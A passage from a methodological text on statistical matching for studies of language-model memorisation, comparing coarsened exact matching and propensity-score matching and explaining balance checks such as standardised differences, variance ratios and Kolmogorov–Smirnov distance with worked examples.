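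Changing the bins of one covariate does not change the limits on imbalance in the others. When sequences are matched on an ordinary distance, improving the match on the number of copies can worsen the match on vocabulary by any amount. Matching within cells also balances combinations of covariates, such as code that has both many copies and rare tokens, to within the width of the bins.

The widths limit the error in the final comparison too. If the expected activity of non-memorised text, $\mu_0$, changes by at most $L_j$ per unit of covariate $j$, and the widest bin of that covariate has width $\varepsilon_j$, then the error $B$ satisfies

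$$|B|\le\sum_{j}L_j\,\varepsilon_j$$

In their 2012 paper, Iacus and colleagues give the limit as the largest of these products instead of their sum. This limit is too low, because gaps on two covariates can shift activity in the same direction.

The limit is a worst case, and the actual error is usually much smaller. With the earlier slopes of 0.5 for log count and 1 for token frequency, the error can't exceed 1.0 if the researcher leaves out M4 and adds token-frequency bins half a unit wide, with edges at 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. The matches are then the same as with nearest neighbours, and the actual error is again 0.04. Without the token-frequency bins, C2, which has rare tokens, would remain in M1's cell and the error would be 0.16.

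Bins also reduce the effect of small measurement errors. An exact count misses near-duplicates, which differ in a few tokens, so a text with a count of 12 may have occurred 14 times. Iacus and colleagues added random errors averaging $1,000 to earnings in the job-training data and repeated the matching 5,000 times. About 98% of the matched controls stayed the same, compared with 81% under Mahalanobis matching. Bins don't correct larger errors, so a licence with thousands of near-duplicates could still be placed several bins too low.

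### What stays unequal inside a bin

Two sequences in the 6–50 bin may have 6 and 50 copies, and these differences may not average out between memorised sequences and controls. Suppose the bin contains 1,000 sequences with 10 copies, of which the model has memorised 10%, and 100 sequences with 40 copies, of which it has memorised 50%. The memorised sequences in the bin then average 20 copies and the controls about 12, and the gap would be the same in a sample ten times as large.

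Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching as an Alternative to Propensity Score Matching*, makes this the main objection to the method. The difference in means inside a cell converges to

$$\delta_c=\mathbb{E}[X\mid\text{memorised},c]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid\text{non-memorised},c]$$

for cell $c$, and $\delta_c$ is generally not zero when the chance of memorisation changes within the bin. More data make the estimate more precise without removing this error. In a follow-up, Wan (2026), in *Post-matching analysis after coarsened exact matching*, questions the common practice of running a simple paired test on the matched data, as if the researcher had randomised units within each cell.

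Iacus and colleagues also recommend supplementing the bins, with either a regression on the original values after matching or a finer match inside each cell. Choosing the nearest control in the cell would match M1 to C1 and discard C2, and the limit set by the bin width would still hold.

Bin edges cause a different problem, because a sequence with 50 copies can match one with 6 but not one with 51. The nearest control may therefore lie in the next bin, as Black, Lalkiya and Lerner (2022) point out in *The Trouble with Coarsened Exact Matching*. If the token-frequency edges in the example moved up by 0.15, an edge would separate M2 at 4.6 from C3 at 4.7, and M2 would have no control. When the edges are arbitrary, Iacus and colleagues suggest trying several positions with the same bin width and keeping the one that retains the most sequences. They find the gain small and try only three positions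 by default.

### The open-ended top bin

M4 has 40,000 copies and C7 has 1,200, yet they share a cell because both have more than 500. The highest bin has no upper limit, so the guarantee fails for the sequences whose counts differ most. Across all four cells, the geometric mean number of copies is 2.8 times as high for the memorised sequences as for the controls. Without the cell containing M4 and C7, the ratio is 1.2.

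Iacus and colleagues regard wide bins for extreme values as a possible advantage. They give the example of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, whose incomes differ greatly in any one year. A caliper would probably leave the two unmatched, but a researcher might sensibly put them in the same bin. Using a wide bin for high copy counts means assuming that a layer's activity stops changing somewhere around 500 copies, which is possible. Prashanth and colleagues found that copies beyond the fifth hardly affect the chance of memorisation, but activity need not level off at the same point.

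Cutting a covariate at its quantiles tends to produce the same problem. When Iacus and colleagues cut positive earnings at the quartiles, their top bin ran from $26,842 to $137,149, a factor of five. Duplication counts are more skewed than earnings, and their top bin could easily span a factor of a thousand.

Logarithmic bins with a closed top avoid this. With edges at every half power of ten, the bins are 1–3, 4–9, 10–31, 32–99, 100–316 and so on up to 31,623–99,999, and two counts in the same bin never differ by more than a factor of about 3.2. M1 keeps C1 but loses C2, which has 4 copies. M2 and M3 keep C3 and C5. M4 falls in the bin 31,623–99,999 and C7 in 1,000–3,162, so M4 has no control and drops out. Any sequence with 100,000 or more copies falls outside the bins, so the researcher has to add a bin or report the exclusion.

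### Too many cells

Closed logarithmic bins are more numerous, and every added bin multiplies the number of cells. Even a modest design with 6 bins for count, 4 for length, 5 for token frequency and 22 domains (the number of component datasets in the Pile) has

$$6\times4\times5\times22=2{,}640$$

cells. A set of 1,000 memorised sequences could occupy at most 1,000 of them. If 1,000 memorised sequences and 1,000 candidates were spread evenly at random, only about 315 of the memorised sequences would share a cell with a control. With 10,000 candidates the figure would be about 977. With 64 sequences in each group, the size of the sample that Eichin and colleagues used for prediction, it would be one or two.

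Iacus and colleagues note that covariates in real data are usually correlated, so units fall into fewer cells and the method finds more matches than it would if units were spread evenly. But memorised and non-memorised text may fall into different cells, which would produce fewer matches.

Automatic bins can be worse than simple bins chosen by hand. A common default divides each covariate into $\log_2(n)+1$ bins of equal width, rounded up, for a sample of $n$ sequences. For 11,000 sequences that is 15 bins, so three continuous covariates and 22 domains would make 74,250 cells. If the researcher used raw counts from 1 to 40,000 instead of their logarithms, the first bin would cover counts up to about 2,700 and contain every sequence in the example except M4.

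When there are too many cells, the first covariates to coarsen are those that matter least to the measurement, meaning those with the smallest $L_j$. Stuart similarly prioritises covariates related to the outcome when samples are small. Iacus and colleagues estimate $L_j$ from the outcomes of the controls alone. In a memorisation study, setting aside a few hundred non-memorised sequences to estimate $L_j$ would be enough, and the outcomes of the sequences to be matched would stay hidden.

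For memorised text, a reasonable order might be:

- **Length.** Using sequences of one fixed length removes this covariate and leaves 660 cells.
- **Domain.** Merging similar sources into four kinds of text, with code kept separate, leaves 120.
- **Token frequency.** Wider bins are tolerable if a regression corrects the remaining gap.
- **Duplication count.** This should come last. The lowest counts need the narrowest bins, since the chance of memorisation changes most among the first few copies.

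Very fine bins may not be necessary. Stuart cites Cochran's 1968 result that five classes remove at least 90% of the bias due to a single continuous covariate. This is encouraging for token frequency, but five classes of duplication count might remove much less bias if the top class has no upper limit.

A researcher can find out which covariate prevents the most matches by widening the bins of one covariate at a time and recording how many memorised sequences gain a control. In the job-training data, Iacus and colleagues found that age was the hardest covariate to match, followed by education.

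### Who is left after cells are dropped

Dropping a cell that contains only controls does no harm, but dropping one that contains only memorised sequences narrows the group the results apply to, as a caliper does, and probably increases its share of lightly repeated text.

Iacus and colleagues matched 176 of 297 trainees in their worked example. The matched trainees were younger than the full group and had lower earnings and middling education. For them, the estimated effect of the training on earnings was −$1,224. For all 297, the estimate was −$555, −$1,323 or −$3,778, depending on how the researchers filled in the missing comparisons for the 121 unmatched trainees. They could not tell from the data which was right. A memorisation study should likewise keep its result for the matched sequences separate from any extrapolation to the rest.

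The losses can be hard to see when there are many covariates. Black and colleagues reanalysed four political science papers with coarsened exact matching and five alternatives. Coarsened exact matching dropped many more treated units and gave less precise estimates. In one case it supported the original claim that judges in contention for the Supreme Court write different opinions when there is a vacancy, whereas all five alternatives gave small negative estimates that were not statistically significant. Its estimates also shifted when Black and colleagues added random numbers as covariates, because irrelevant covariates split the cells and change which units remain. They advise against ever using the method alone. However, their evidence mostly concerns the automatic bins, and Iacus and colleagues recommend choosing bins by hand.

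### The 2026 evaluation

Wan compared coarsened exact matching with propensity-score matching, which pairs units by their estimated probability of treatment. In the main simulations, each sample had 5,000 units, about 30% of them treated, and two, five or seven independent, normally distributed covariates. Wan coarsened each covariate into either three groups or the automatic number of bins, which was 14 at this sample size. The propensity scores came from a correctly specified model, and the caliper was 0.2 standard deviations of the logit of the score.

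Another set of simulations had two covariates and an effect that varied between units. Wan repeated each setting 2,000 times and calculated the average error of a plain difference in means and of a regression-adjusted estimate. The regression model had the correct form in the linear settings but not in the curved ones.

| Setting | True effect | Analysis | Propensity score | Automatic bins | Three groups |
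|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10% treated | 0.72 | plain difference | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| | | regression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Linear, 30% treated | 0.86 | plain difference | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| | | regression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Curved, 10% treated | 1.75 | plain difference | −0.15 | −0.18 | −1.31 |
| | | regression | −0.01 | −0.04 | −1.11 |
| Curved, 30% treated | 1.48 | plain difference | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.76 |
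| | | regression | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.75 |

With two covariates, the automatic bins did almost as well as the propensity score. Using three groups worked badly unless the regression was correct. The outer groups extend to the most extreme unit in the sample, much like the bin for counts over 500.

When Wan increased the sample from 2,500 to 12,500 units in the simulations with five covariates, the imbalance left by coarsened exact matching did not shrink towards zero. With seven covariates, the automatic bins make about 105 million cells for 5,000 units, and so few units had a match that the estimates became erratic even with the correct regression. Three groups per covariate make only 2,187 cells. Matching on these coarser groups gave slightly better results than the propensity score when the regression was correct, but worse results when it was wrong.

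Iacus and colleagues had obtained the opposite ranking to Wan's in a simulation with a true effect of $1,000. Their average error was less than $1 with coarsened exact matching and $260 with propensity scores. But they estimated the propensity scores with a misspecified model, whereas Wan used the correct one. The effect in their simulation was also the same for everyone, so coarsened exact matching could drop an average of 65 of the 151 treated units without changing the quantity it was estimating. Wan's covariates were independent, which makes it unusually difficult to find treated and control units in the same cell, as coarsened exact matching requires.

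## Propensity-score matching: theory, simulations and a dispute

Every covariate added to coarsened exact matching multiplies the number of cells. Propensity-score matching avoids this by reducing all the covariates to one number and matching on that. For a sequence with covariates $x$, the propensity score is

$$e(x)=P(\text{memorised}\mid x)$$

or the share of sequences with those covariates that the model recites. Researchers seldom know this share, so they estimate it, usually with a logistic regression. This predicts the logit of the score, which is the logarithm of the odds $e/(1-e)$. An invented example with two covariates is

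$$\ln\frac{e}{1-e}=-4+1.0\,\log_{10}(\text{copies})+0.8\,\text{code}$$

where "code" is 1 for code and 0 for web text. A web sequence with 100 copies has a logit of −4 + 2 = −2, which corresponds to a score of 0.12. A code sequence with about 16 copies has a logit of −4 + 1.2 + 0.8, which is also −2.

### Why equal scores balance groups but not pairs

The method comes from Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*. They proved that among units with the same score, the covariates are independent of group membership. In the case of memorised text, this follows from Bayes' rule:

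$$P(x\mid\text{memorised},e)=\frac{P(\text{memorised}\mid x)\,P(x\mid e)}{P(\text{memorised}\mid e)}=\frac{e\,P(x\mid e)}{e}=P(x\mid e)$$

The same calculation for non-memorised sequences also gives $P(x\mid e)$, so the two groups have the same mix of covariates at every value of the score.

Suppose 1,000 sequences have a score of 0.12, of which 800 are web sequences with 100 copies and 200 are code sequences with 16 copies:

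| Kind of sequence | Total | Memorised | Non-memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, 100 copies | 800 | 96 | 704 |
| Code, 16 copies | 200 | 24 | 176 |

Both the memorised and the non-memorised group are 80% web text, but if a researcher pairs memorised sequences with controls at random, 32% of the pairs will combine web text with code. The memorised sequence is the web text in half of those pairs, so the differences cancel on average. The share of web text will typically differ between the groups by about 1 percentage point with 2,500 pairs, and by 11 points with 25 pairs.

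A single propensity score can balance many covariates. Rosenbaum and Rubin compared heart patients who had bypass surgery with those who had drug treatment, using 74 covariates. Before adjustment, the median F statistic for the difference between the groups was 10.9 and the largest was 51.8. After they divided the patients into five classes by estimated propensity score, the median was 0.2 and the largest was 3.6, which is better balance than random assignment within the classes would have produced.

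The balancing property concerns only covariates and group labels, so it holds for memorised text even though nobody assigned sequences to be memorised. Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023) reiterate in *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects* that the score should not include outcomes, so the regression that estimates it must leave out the internal measurements that the study will compare.

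### From a regression to matched pairs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts membership of the memorised group from the covariates.
2. Compute the logit of the score for every memorised sequence and every candidate.
3. Match each memorised sequence to a candidate whose logit lies within a caliper.
4. Compare the covariates themselves in the two matched groups.
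5. If a covariate remains unbalanced, add terms for it to the regression and repeat.

The logit is a better scale than the score because most sequences have scores close to zero. Scores of 0.01 and 0.02 differ by only 0.01, but their logits differ by 0.70, which in the invented model corresponds to a fivefold difference in copies. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 also differ by 0.01, but their logits differ by 0.04, which corresponds to a 1.1-fold difference in copies.

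In step 3, many candidates may be equally close, especially among sequences with two or three copies. Software often takes the first one in the file, which can change the result considerably. Bestehorn, Bestehorn and colleagues (2018), in *A deterministic balancing score algorithm to avoid common pitfalls*, formed 1,502 pairs of heart-valve patients who agreed exactly on all 19 variables. In one run, 4.9% of the patients who had open surgery died in hospital, against 2.2% of those who had the less invasive procedure. When the researchers reversed the sort order of one variable, the death rates were 2.8% and 2.1%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Averaged over 10,000 random selections, the figures were 3.5% and 2.1%. Files of training text are often in document order, so the first candidates could all come from one source. Choosing at random among ties, and averaging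 over many repetitions, avoids this dependence on file order.

The usual regression diagnostics are of little use in steps 4 and 5. Stuart explains that the score model is meant to balance the covariates, so its accuracy as a classifier and correlation among its inputs matter little. The model can therefore include both mean and median token frequency. If balance is poor, she suggests adding squared terms and interactions.

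A score model that is linear in log count may well fit memorised text poorly. In Prashanth and colleagues' data, extra copies hardly mattered beyond about five, so the slope probably needs to change there. It may also need to be different for code. Stuart reports that omitting a squared term from the score model usually does less harm than omitting it from a model of the outcome, though she considers the evidence limited.

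Most published studies skip step 5. In *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, King and Nielsen (2019) read 230 articles that applied the method to real data and found that only 6% had alternated between estimating the score and checking covariate balance.

### The caliper of 0.2 standard deviations

The most common rule sets the caliper at

$$c=0.2\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_0^2}{2}}$$

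where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of the logit in the memorised and non-memorised groups. The main evidence for it comes from Austin (2010), in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching when estimating differences in means*. He simulated samples of 10,000 patients with ten covariates, about a quarter of them treated, and matched each sample at 50 caliper widths from 0.05 to 2.50 standard deviations. For each size of effect, he repeated this on 1,000 samples.

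A narrow caliper reduces bias but discards more pairs, which makes the estimate less precise. Austin combined the two in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true effect. For differences in means, the width with the smallest error depended on the kind of covariates:

| Covariates | Best width, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Ten normal, independent | 0.20 |
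| Ten normal, correlated | 0.10 |
| Five normal, five binary | 0.35 |
| One normal, nine binary | 0.55 |
| Ten binary | 0.80 |

The last two rows matter little, because all caliper widths did about equally well when at most one covariate was continuous. A caliper of 0.2 removed at least 99.3% of the bias in differences in means, and confidence intervals had roughly the right coverage at any caliper width up to 0.35.

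These results suit a study that compares average activity, since activity is a continuous outcome. But Austin did not examine whether the caliper balanced the covariates or test rare treatments. Stuart adds that the caliper should be narrower when the logit varies much more in the treated group than among the controls. The logit may well vary much more for memorised sequences, which can have anywhere from one copy to tens of thousands, while most non-memorised sequences have few.

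### A web sequence with a code control

The caliper limits only the difference in logits. If the standard deviation of the logit is 1.0, the caliper is 0.2. Under the invented model, a web sequence with 100 copies can then be matched to web controls with 63 to 158 copies, but also to code controls with 10 to 25 copies.

Two candidates from the earlier worked example fall in these ranges. C6 is web text with 110 copies, and its logit is 0.04 away from the memorised sequence's. C4 is code with 15 copies, but its logit is only 0.02 away, so nearest-neighbour matching on the score chooses C4. If activity rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in copies, as before, the difference in copies alone gives this pair an error of 0.41, in addition to any difference between code and web text. Narrowing the caliper to 0.03 would make things worse, because it would exclude C6 and keep C4.

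One repair is to match exactly on domain and use the score only within each domain. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that matching on the score together with any chosen covariates still balances the other covariates. Exact matching on domain makes C4 ineligible, so C6 becomes the match. Fitting a separate regression for each domain also makes sense if there are enough memorised sequences.

Even with exact matching on domain, differences in other covariates can offset each other in the score. If the regression also gave token frequency a coefficient of 0.5, a web sequence with 100 copies and a mean log frequency of 4.4 would have the same score as another with 32 copies and a mean log frequency of 5.4.

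A distance within a score caliper deals with this. In the version that Stuart describes, the researcher chooses a few key covariates $Z$ and computes

$$D_{ij}=\begin{cases}(Z_i-Z_j)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(Z_i-Z_j) & \text{if } |\operatorname{logit}(e_i)-\operatorname{logit}(e_j)|\le c\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the key covariates. The score decides which candidates are eligible, and the distance chooses among them. With log count as the only key covariate, C6 is 0.04 away from the memorised sequence and C4 is 0.82 away, so C6 is the match. If the pool did not contain C6 or any similar web text, however, this method would still accept C4. Exact matching on domain would leave the sequence without a control, which is usually preferable.

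### When memorisation is rare

In the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues, the model reproduced fewer than 1% of the passages. A researcher who samples a corpus at random will therefore collect far more non-memorised sequences than memorised ones, and this large pool of controls helps matching. Rosenbaum and Rubin report simulations with 50 treated units whose scores initially differed from the controls' by about one standard deviation. Score matching removed 67% of the initial bias with 100 potential controls and 90% with 200.

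To save computing time, researchers often fit the regression on all the memorised sequences and a small random share $r$ of the others. This multiplies the odds of memorisation by $1/r$ at every value of the covariates, so

$$\operatorname{logit}\,e_{\text{sample}}(x)=\operatorname{logit}\,e(x)+\ln\frac{1}{r}$$

The intercept shifts and the other coefficients stay the same, apart from sampling error. If the researcher keeps 3% of the non-memorised sequences, every logit rises by 3.5. In the invented model, the score of M1 (3 copies) rises from 0.03 to 0.50 and that of M4 (40,000 copies) from 0.65 to 0.98. Their logits differ by 4.1 before and after.

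Matching on the logit therefore produces the same pairs, whereas a caliper on the raw score would not. *A Note on Adapting Propensity Score Matching and Selection Models* (Heckman and Todd, 2009) concludes more generally that matching can use scores from samples with the wrong group proportions, because the odds in such a sample rise and fall with the true odds. The regression needs only the subsample, but the researcher should search the whole pool for controls, since computing a logit for each candidate takes little time.

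The constant shift depends on random sampling. If the researcher keeps more of the heavily repeated controls, $r$ varies with the count and the coefficient on count changes too. The resulting scores still balance the sample used to estimate them, but they no longer suit the full pool.

The rarity of memorised sequences also limits how many coefficients the regression can estimate reliably. With 64 memorised sequences and 22 domains, some domains will probably contain no memorised sequences, and the regression will push the propensity scores in those domains towards zero.

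### When memorisation is nearly certain

Scores can also be too high. Rosenbaum and Rubin's results on treatment effects require every score to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Matching memorised text requires the same condition, because at a score of 1 there are no controls. Scores slightly below 1 also cause difficulty. At 0.98 there is one non-memorised sequence for every 49 memorised ones, an extreme case of the shortage that Sävje describes.

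Very high duplication counts could produce such scores. Before concluding that controls don't exist, a researcher should correct the scores for subsampling. M4 in the example scored 0.98 because only 3% of the non-memorised text was kept. Corrected for this, its score is 0.65, so about a third of such sequences would be non-memorised, and a search of the full corpus might find a control. The estimate of 0.65 also needs checking against an actual count, because a regression fitted mostly to lightly repeated text is extrapolating at 40,000 copies.

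If the true score is close to 1, leaving the count out of the regression makes the scores look better without solving the problem. Stuart compares this to a study of adolescents in which every heavy drug user is also a heavy drinker, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. If a model recites every sequence with more than 10,000 copies, no score can separate recitation from repetition among those sequences.

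### King and Nielsen's case against the method

King and Nielsen argue that matching on the propensity score can make the groups less alike. They compare two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomised experiment, chance alone decides who receives the treatment, so the groups differ somewhat in any one sample. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher pairs units with identical covariates and then randomises within each pair, so the groups match exactly on those covariates. Mahalanobis and coarsened exact matching can approach the blocked experiment as the researcher tightens them, but score matching can approach only the randomised one, because units with equal scores may have different covariates.

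Once the remaining pairs all have nearly equal scores, narrowing the caliper further drops pairs almost at random, because the small remaining differences in score carry almost no information about the covariates. Dropping units at random tends to increase imbalance. Suppose the memorised and control groups each consist of one code and one web sequence, so that they are perfectly balanced. If a researcher drops one sequence from each group at random, the remaining pair combines code with web text half the time. In larger samples, the expected squared difference between the group means is proportional to $1/n$, so discarding half the pairs at random doubles it. King and Nielsen call this increase in imbalance the propensity score matching paradox.

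They support the argument with simulations and real data. In one simulation, each of 1,000 data sets combined 25 closely matched pairs, 50 units from a completely randomised experiment, and 50 controls that resembled no treated unit. Both Mahalanobis and score matching discarded those 50 controls first. Mahalanobis matching then discarded the randomised units before the matched pairs, but score matching discarded both in no particular order.

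Another simulation had two covariates, 100 treated units, 100 controls and a true effect of 2. King and Nielsen fitted 512 different regressions to each matched sample and measured how much the estimates varied. As they narrowed the caliper, the variation kept falling under Mahalanobis matching, but under score matching it fell at first and eventually rose sharply. The largest of the 512 estimates followed the same pattern, which matters if researchers tend to report the result they prefer.

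The real data came from a study of civic education in Kenya with 3,141 respondents and a study of foreign aid and armed conflict with 2,627 observations. Score matching initially left the groups less alike than before matching in the Kenyan data, but more alike in the aid data. In both, then narrowing the caliper immediately increased the imbalance, while the other two methods generally reduced it as they discarded more data. King and Nielsen found similar patterns in almost all of more than 20 unpublished data sets, although in a few that began with severe imbalance, score matching reduced it for a while.

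### The 2024 reply

Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that the paradox comes from unsuitable measures of imbalance and bias. King and Nielsen measured imbalance as the average distance between units, which is never negative. If one memorised sequence has more copies than its control and another has fewer, the two differences cancel in the group means but add up in the average distance. Other researchers have used the distance between the group means, which has a similar defect across repeated samples. It grows as samples shrink, even if neither group tends to have higher values.

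Wan also objects to judging bias by the largest of 512 estimates. The largest of many unbiased estimates is too high on average in any design, including a randomised trial, so this excess is not evidence of confounding. A researcher who chooses one regression in advance avoids this problem.

To test the argument, Wan simulated 5,000 samples of 1,500 units with five covariates and about 30% treated, and narrowed the caliper in stages from 20 standard deviations to 0.0002. The distance between the group means fell until the caliper reached 0.2 and then rose, as King and Nielsen would predict. But the average signed standardised difference of the covariate Wan tracked fell to about zero at 0.2 and stayed there. At that width and below, even regressions that omitted relevant covariates gave nearly unbiased estimates. In another set of simulations, the true effect was 1 and the outcome had a curved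 relationship with the covariates. A linear regression on the unmatched data gave an average estimate of 1.37, but the same regression was nearly unbiased after matching with a caliper of 0.2.

### One matched set or many

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Wan's simulations reproduce the rise in imbalance, and Wan accepts that score matching is usually less efficient than matching on the covariates and needs a correct score model. The reply shows that the remaining differences between groups average out over many samples, but not that they are small in any one sample.

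A researcher who studies one language model usually has only one matched set, so the size of a chance difference matters. In a completely randomised comparison with $n$ sequences in each group, the standardised difference of a covariate varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. With 64 pairs this is 0.18, and a given covariate has a 57% chance of differing by more than 0.1 standard deviations. With 5,000 pairs it is 0.02, and a difference above 0.1 is very unlikely. King and Nielsen say that score matching is easier to justify when a very large sample remains after matching. Large corpora often provide such a sample for lightly repeated text, but seldom for text with thousands of copies.

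Wan questions narrowing the caliper further once the covariates are balanced. This is sensible advice, but it does not fully answer King and Nielsen, because in the Kenyan data the damage was already present before they applied any caliper. Memorised and non-memorised text usually differ greatly in duplication counts, so score matching should help at first. After exact matching on domain and a caliper on the count, the score has much less imbalance left to remove, and King and Nielsen warn that further pruning will then do harm sooner. They recommend plotting imbalance against the number of discarded units. A researcher can do this before seeing any activations and stop pruning where the curve turns upwards.

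There is little reason to match on the score alone for the four covariates common in memorisation studies. Direct matching on domain and count is feasible and produces pairs that are individually alike, which studies of single pairs require. The score is more useful when the researcher wants to balance dozens of further properties, such as the share of digits, the amount of punctuation or the passage's position in its document. Stuart mentions studies with 50 or even 100 covariates. With so many covariates, the score can set the caliper, and the distance used to choose matches within the caliper can cover the count and token frequency.

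Regression adjustment can correct much of the chance imbalance that remains after matching, whichever method produces the pairs. In Wan's simulations, regressing on all the matching covariates also gave standard errors close to the true variation of the estimates, while a simple difference in means often did not.

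## Balance checks: how alike the matched groups must be

King and Nielsen disagreed with Wan partly about how to measure imbalance. Most published studies use the standardised difference, which is the gap between two group means divided by a standard deviation. It has no units, so researchers can compare imbalance in duplication count, token frequency and domain on one scale.

### The standardised difference

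Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, gives one version for continuous covariates and one for yes/no covariates. For a continuous covariate it is

$$d=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_0^2)/2}}$$

where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_0$ are the means of the memorised sequences and the controls, and $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are their variances. For a yes/no covariate, such as whether a sequence is code, the means become the shares $p_1$ and $p_0$. A share $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so

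$$d=\frac{p_1-p_0}{\sqrt{[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)]/2}}$$

If code makes up half of the memorised group and a tenth of the controls, $d$ is 0.97. The same gap in percentage points gives a larger $d$ when the property is rare. Shares of 1% and 3% give 0.14, while shares of 49% and 51% give 0.04. A covariate with several categories needs a separate $d$ for each category.

Stuart divides by the standard deviation of the full treated group alone. In the worked example, the log counts of the memorised sequences vary about twice as much as those of the candidates, so her version gives 0.33 before matching, while Austin's gives 0.42. A study can use either version if it states which. If the analysis weights the controls, because several memorised sequences share a control or because the match used bins, the balance measures need the same weights.

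### One standard deviation before and after matching

Stuart also advises using the same standard deviation before and after matching. Matching changes a covariate's spread as well as its mean, so if the standard deviation is recalculated after matching, the standardised difference can change even when the difference in means does not. The log10 counts in the worked example (four memorised sequences, seven candidates, three accepted pairs) show the size of this effect.

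| Comparison | Gap in mean log10 count | Standard deviation | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All memorised sequences and all candidates | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.42 |
| The three accepted pairs | 0.144 | 1.45 | 0.099 |
| The same pairs, standard deviation without M4 | 0.144 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| The three pairs, plus M4 forced onto C7 | 0.49 | 1.45 | 0.34 |

Many studies accept a match if every standardised difference is below 0.1. The second row passes that test and the third fails it, although both describe the same six sequences. M4 has no control and is not compared, but its 40,000 copies increase the denominator in the second row. Because the denominator is the same before and after matching, the fall from 0.42 to 0.099 is a fair measure of what matching achieved, but it does not show that the remaining gap is small. In both rows the memorised sequences have about 1.4 times as many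 copies as their controls.

The problem is far worse with raw counts. The three pairs differ by 11 copies on average, but M4 raises the standard deviation to about 14,000, so the standardised difference is 0.0008. Adding 1,000 copies to every control would match M1, which has 3 copies, with a control that has 1,002, and the standardised difference would still be only −0.07.

A researcher should therefore take logarithms of a covariate as skewed as duplication count before checking balance. It also helps to report the gap as a ratio of copies, which does not depend on the denominator, and to repeat the calculation without the sequences that dropped out. If the result changes, as it does here, the threshold cannot establish whether the groups are balanced.

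### Why significance tests mislead

Some studies instead test whether the matched groups differ significantly on each covariate, and treat a non-significant result as evidence of balance. For a standardised difference $d$ and $n$ sequences in each group, the usual test statistic is roughly $d\sqrt{n/2}$, and values above about 2 count as significant. A standardised difference of 0.2 gives a statistic of 10 with 5,000 sequences per group, but 1.4 with 100. A researcher could therefore pass the test by discarding 98% of the data at random, which would not make the groups more alike. In the worked example, the difference in log count is not significant even before matching.

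The test can also fail a good match. With 10,000 sequences per group, a difference of 0.05 gives 3.5.

Stuart's more basic objection is that balance is a property of the sample at hand. A test assesses whether the difference could have arisen by chance in drawing the sample from a larger population. But if the memorised sequences have more copies by chance, that shifts the result of this study as much as a systematic difference would.

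Stuart mentions the counterargument that a smaller sample also makes the final analysis less able to detect an effect, so a proportionally weaker balance test is appropriate. She replies that this trades one kind of error against another, and the two may not be equally serious. *Randomization Tests to Assess Covariate Balance When Designing and Analyzing Matched Datasets* (2018) does use such tests, both to judge a match and to build confidence intervals from it. These intervals did better than standard ones in some respects, but for one outcome they contained the true value too rarely.

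It is still useful to know how large a standardised difference chance alone could produce. Austin estimates this by randomly swapping the covariate values within each pair and recalculating $d$, 1,000 times. In his data on heart patients, $d$ for haemoglobin could be as large as ±0.23 by chance with 100 pairs, and ±0.17 with 200. For a history of high blood lipids in the full matched sample of 2,430 pairs, the range was only ±0.006. A difference well outside the range suggests a fault in the matching procedure, such as consistently choosing controls with too few copies. In the worked example, all three controls have fewer copies than their partners. This would happen by chance one time in eight if either direction were equally likely, but chance would not plausibly explain the same pattern in 1,000 pairs.

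### Equal means, different groups

Two groups can have the same mean on a covariate and still differ in ways that affect the result. Suppose activity increases with the square of the covariate. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the group with the larger variance will have higher average activity. The simplest check is the variance ratio, which is the variance in the memorised group divided by the variance in the controls. It should be near 1.

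Austin's study of heart patients shows that variance ratios can reveal imbalances that standardised differences miss. He matched patients who left hospital with a statin prescription to patients who left without one, using a propensity score based on 24 covariates. After matching, no standardised difference exceeded 0.03, but the variance ratios of six of the 11 continuous covariates lay outside 0.92 to 1.08, the range he used as a rough guide to chance variation. The ratio for sodium was 0.77, and the ratio for white blood cell count had gone from 0.82 before matching to 1.26 after. When he modelled the effects of six covariates on the score as curves instead of straight lines, ten of the 11 ratios fell between 0.93 and 1.03, and the ratio for sodium rose to 0.91.

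Products of covariates need checking too. Suppose half of the sequences in each group have many copies and half contain rare tokens. If the rare tokens occur only in sequences with many copies in the memorised group, but only in sequences with few copies in the control group, each covariate looks perfectly balanced on its own. This is plausible because Prashanth and colleagues found that sequences with few copies are more likely to be memorised if they contain no rare tokens. Comparing the mean of the product of the two covariates between groups would reveal the difference.

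In one of Austin's simulations, treatment had no effect, and both the outcome and the chance of treatment depended on two covariates and their product. When the score model left out the product, the standardised difference was only 0.04 for each covariate but 0.45 for their product, and the average estimated effect was 0.35 instead of zero. When the model included the product, the average estimate fell to 0.02.

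A quantile plot compares a covariate's whole distribution in the two groups by plotting each quantile in one group against the same quantile in the other. The points lie on the diagonal if the distributions are the same. For duplication counts, the plot needs logarithmic axes, and the upper end deserves the closest look. In Austin's data, matching removed most of the age difference, but a small difference remained in the upper tail.

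The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance reduces such a comparison to one number:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_1(x)-F_0(x)\right|$$

where $F_1(x)$ and $F_0(x)$ are the shares of memorised sequences and controls with values of at most $x$. If 60% of the memorised sequences and 75% of the controls have at most 10 copies, $D$ is at least 0.15. Because it depends only on the order of the values, $D$ is the same for raw counts and for logarithms, which avoids the trouble with M4's count. But for the same reason it ignores how far apart the values are. With M4 forced onto C7, $D$ is 0.25 whether C7 has 1,200 copies or 39,000. It suits the bulk of the distribution better than the tail, and with only a few pairs it cannot be small unless it is zero.
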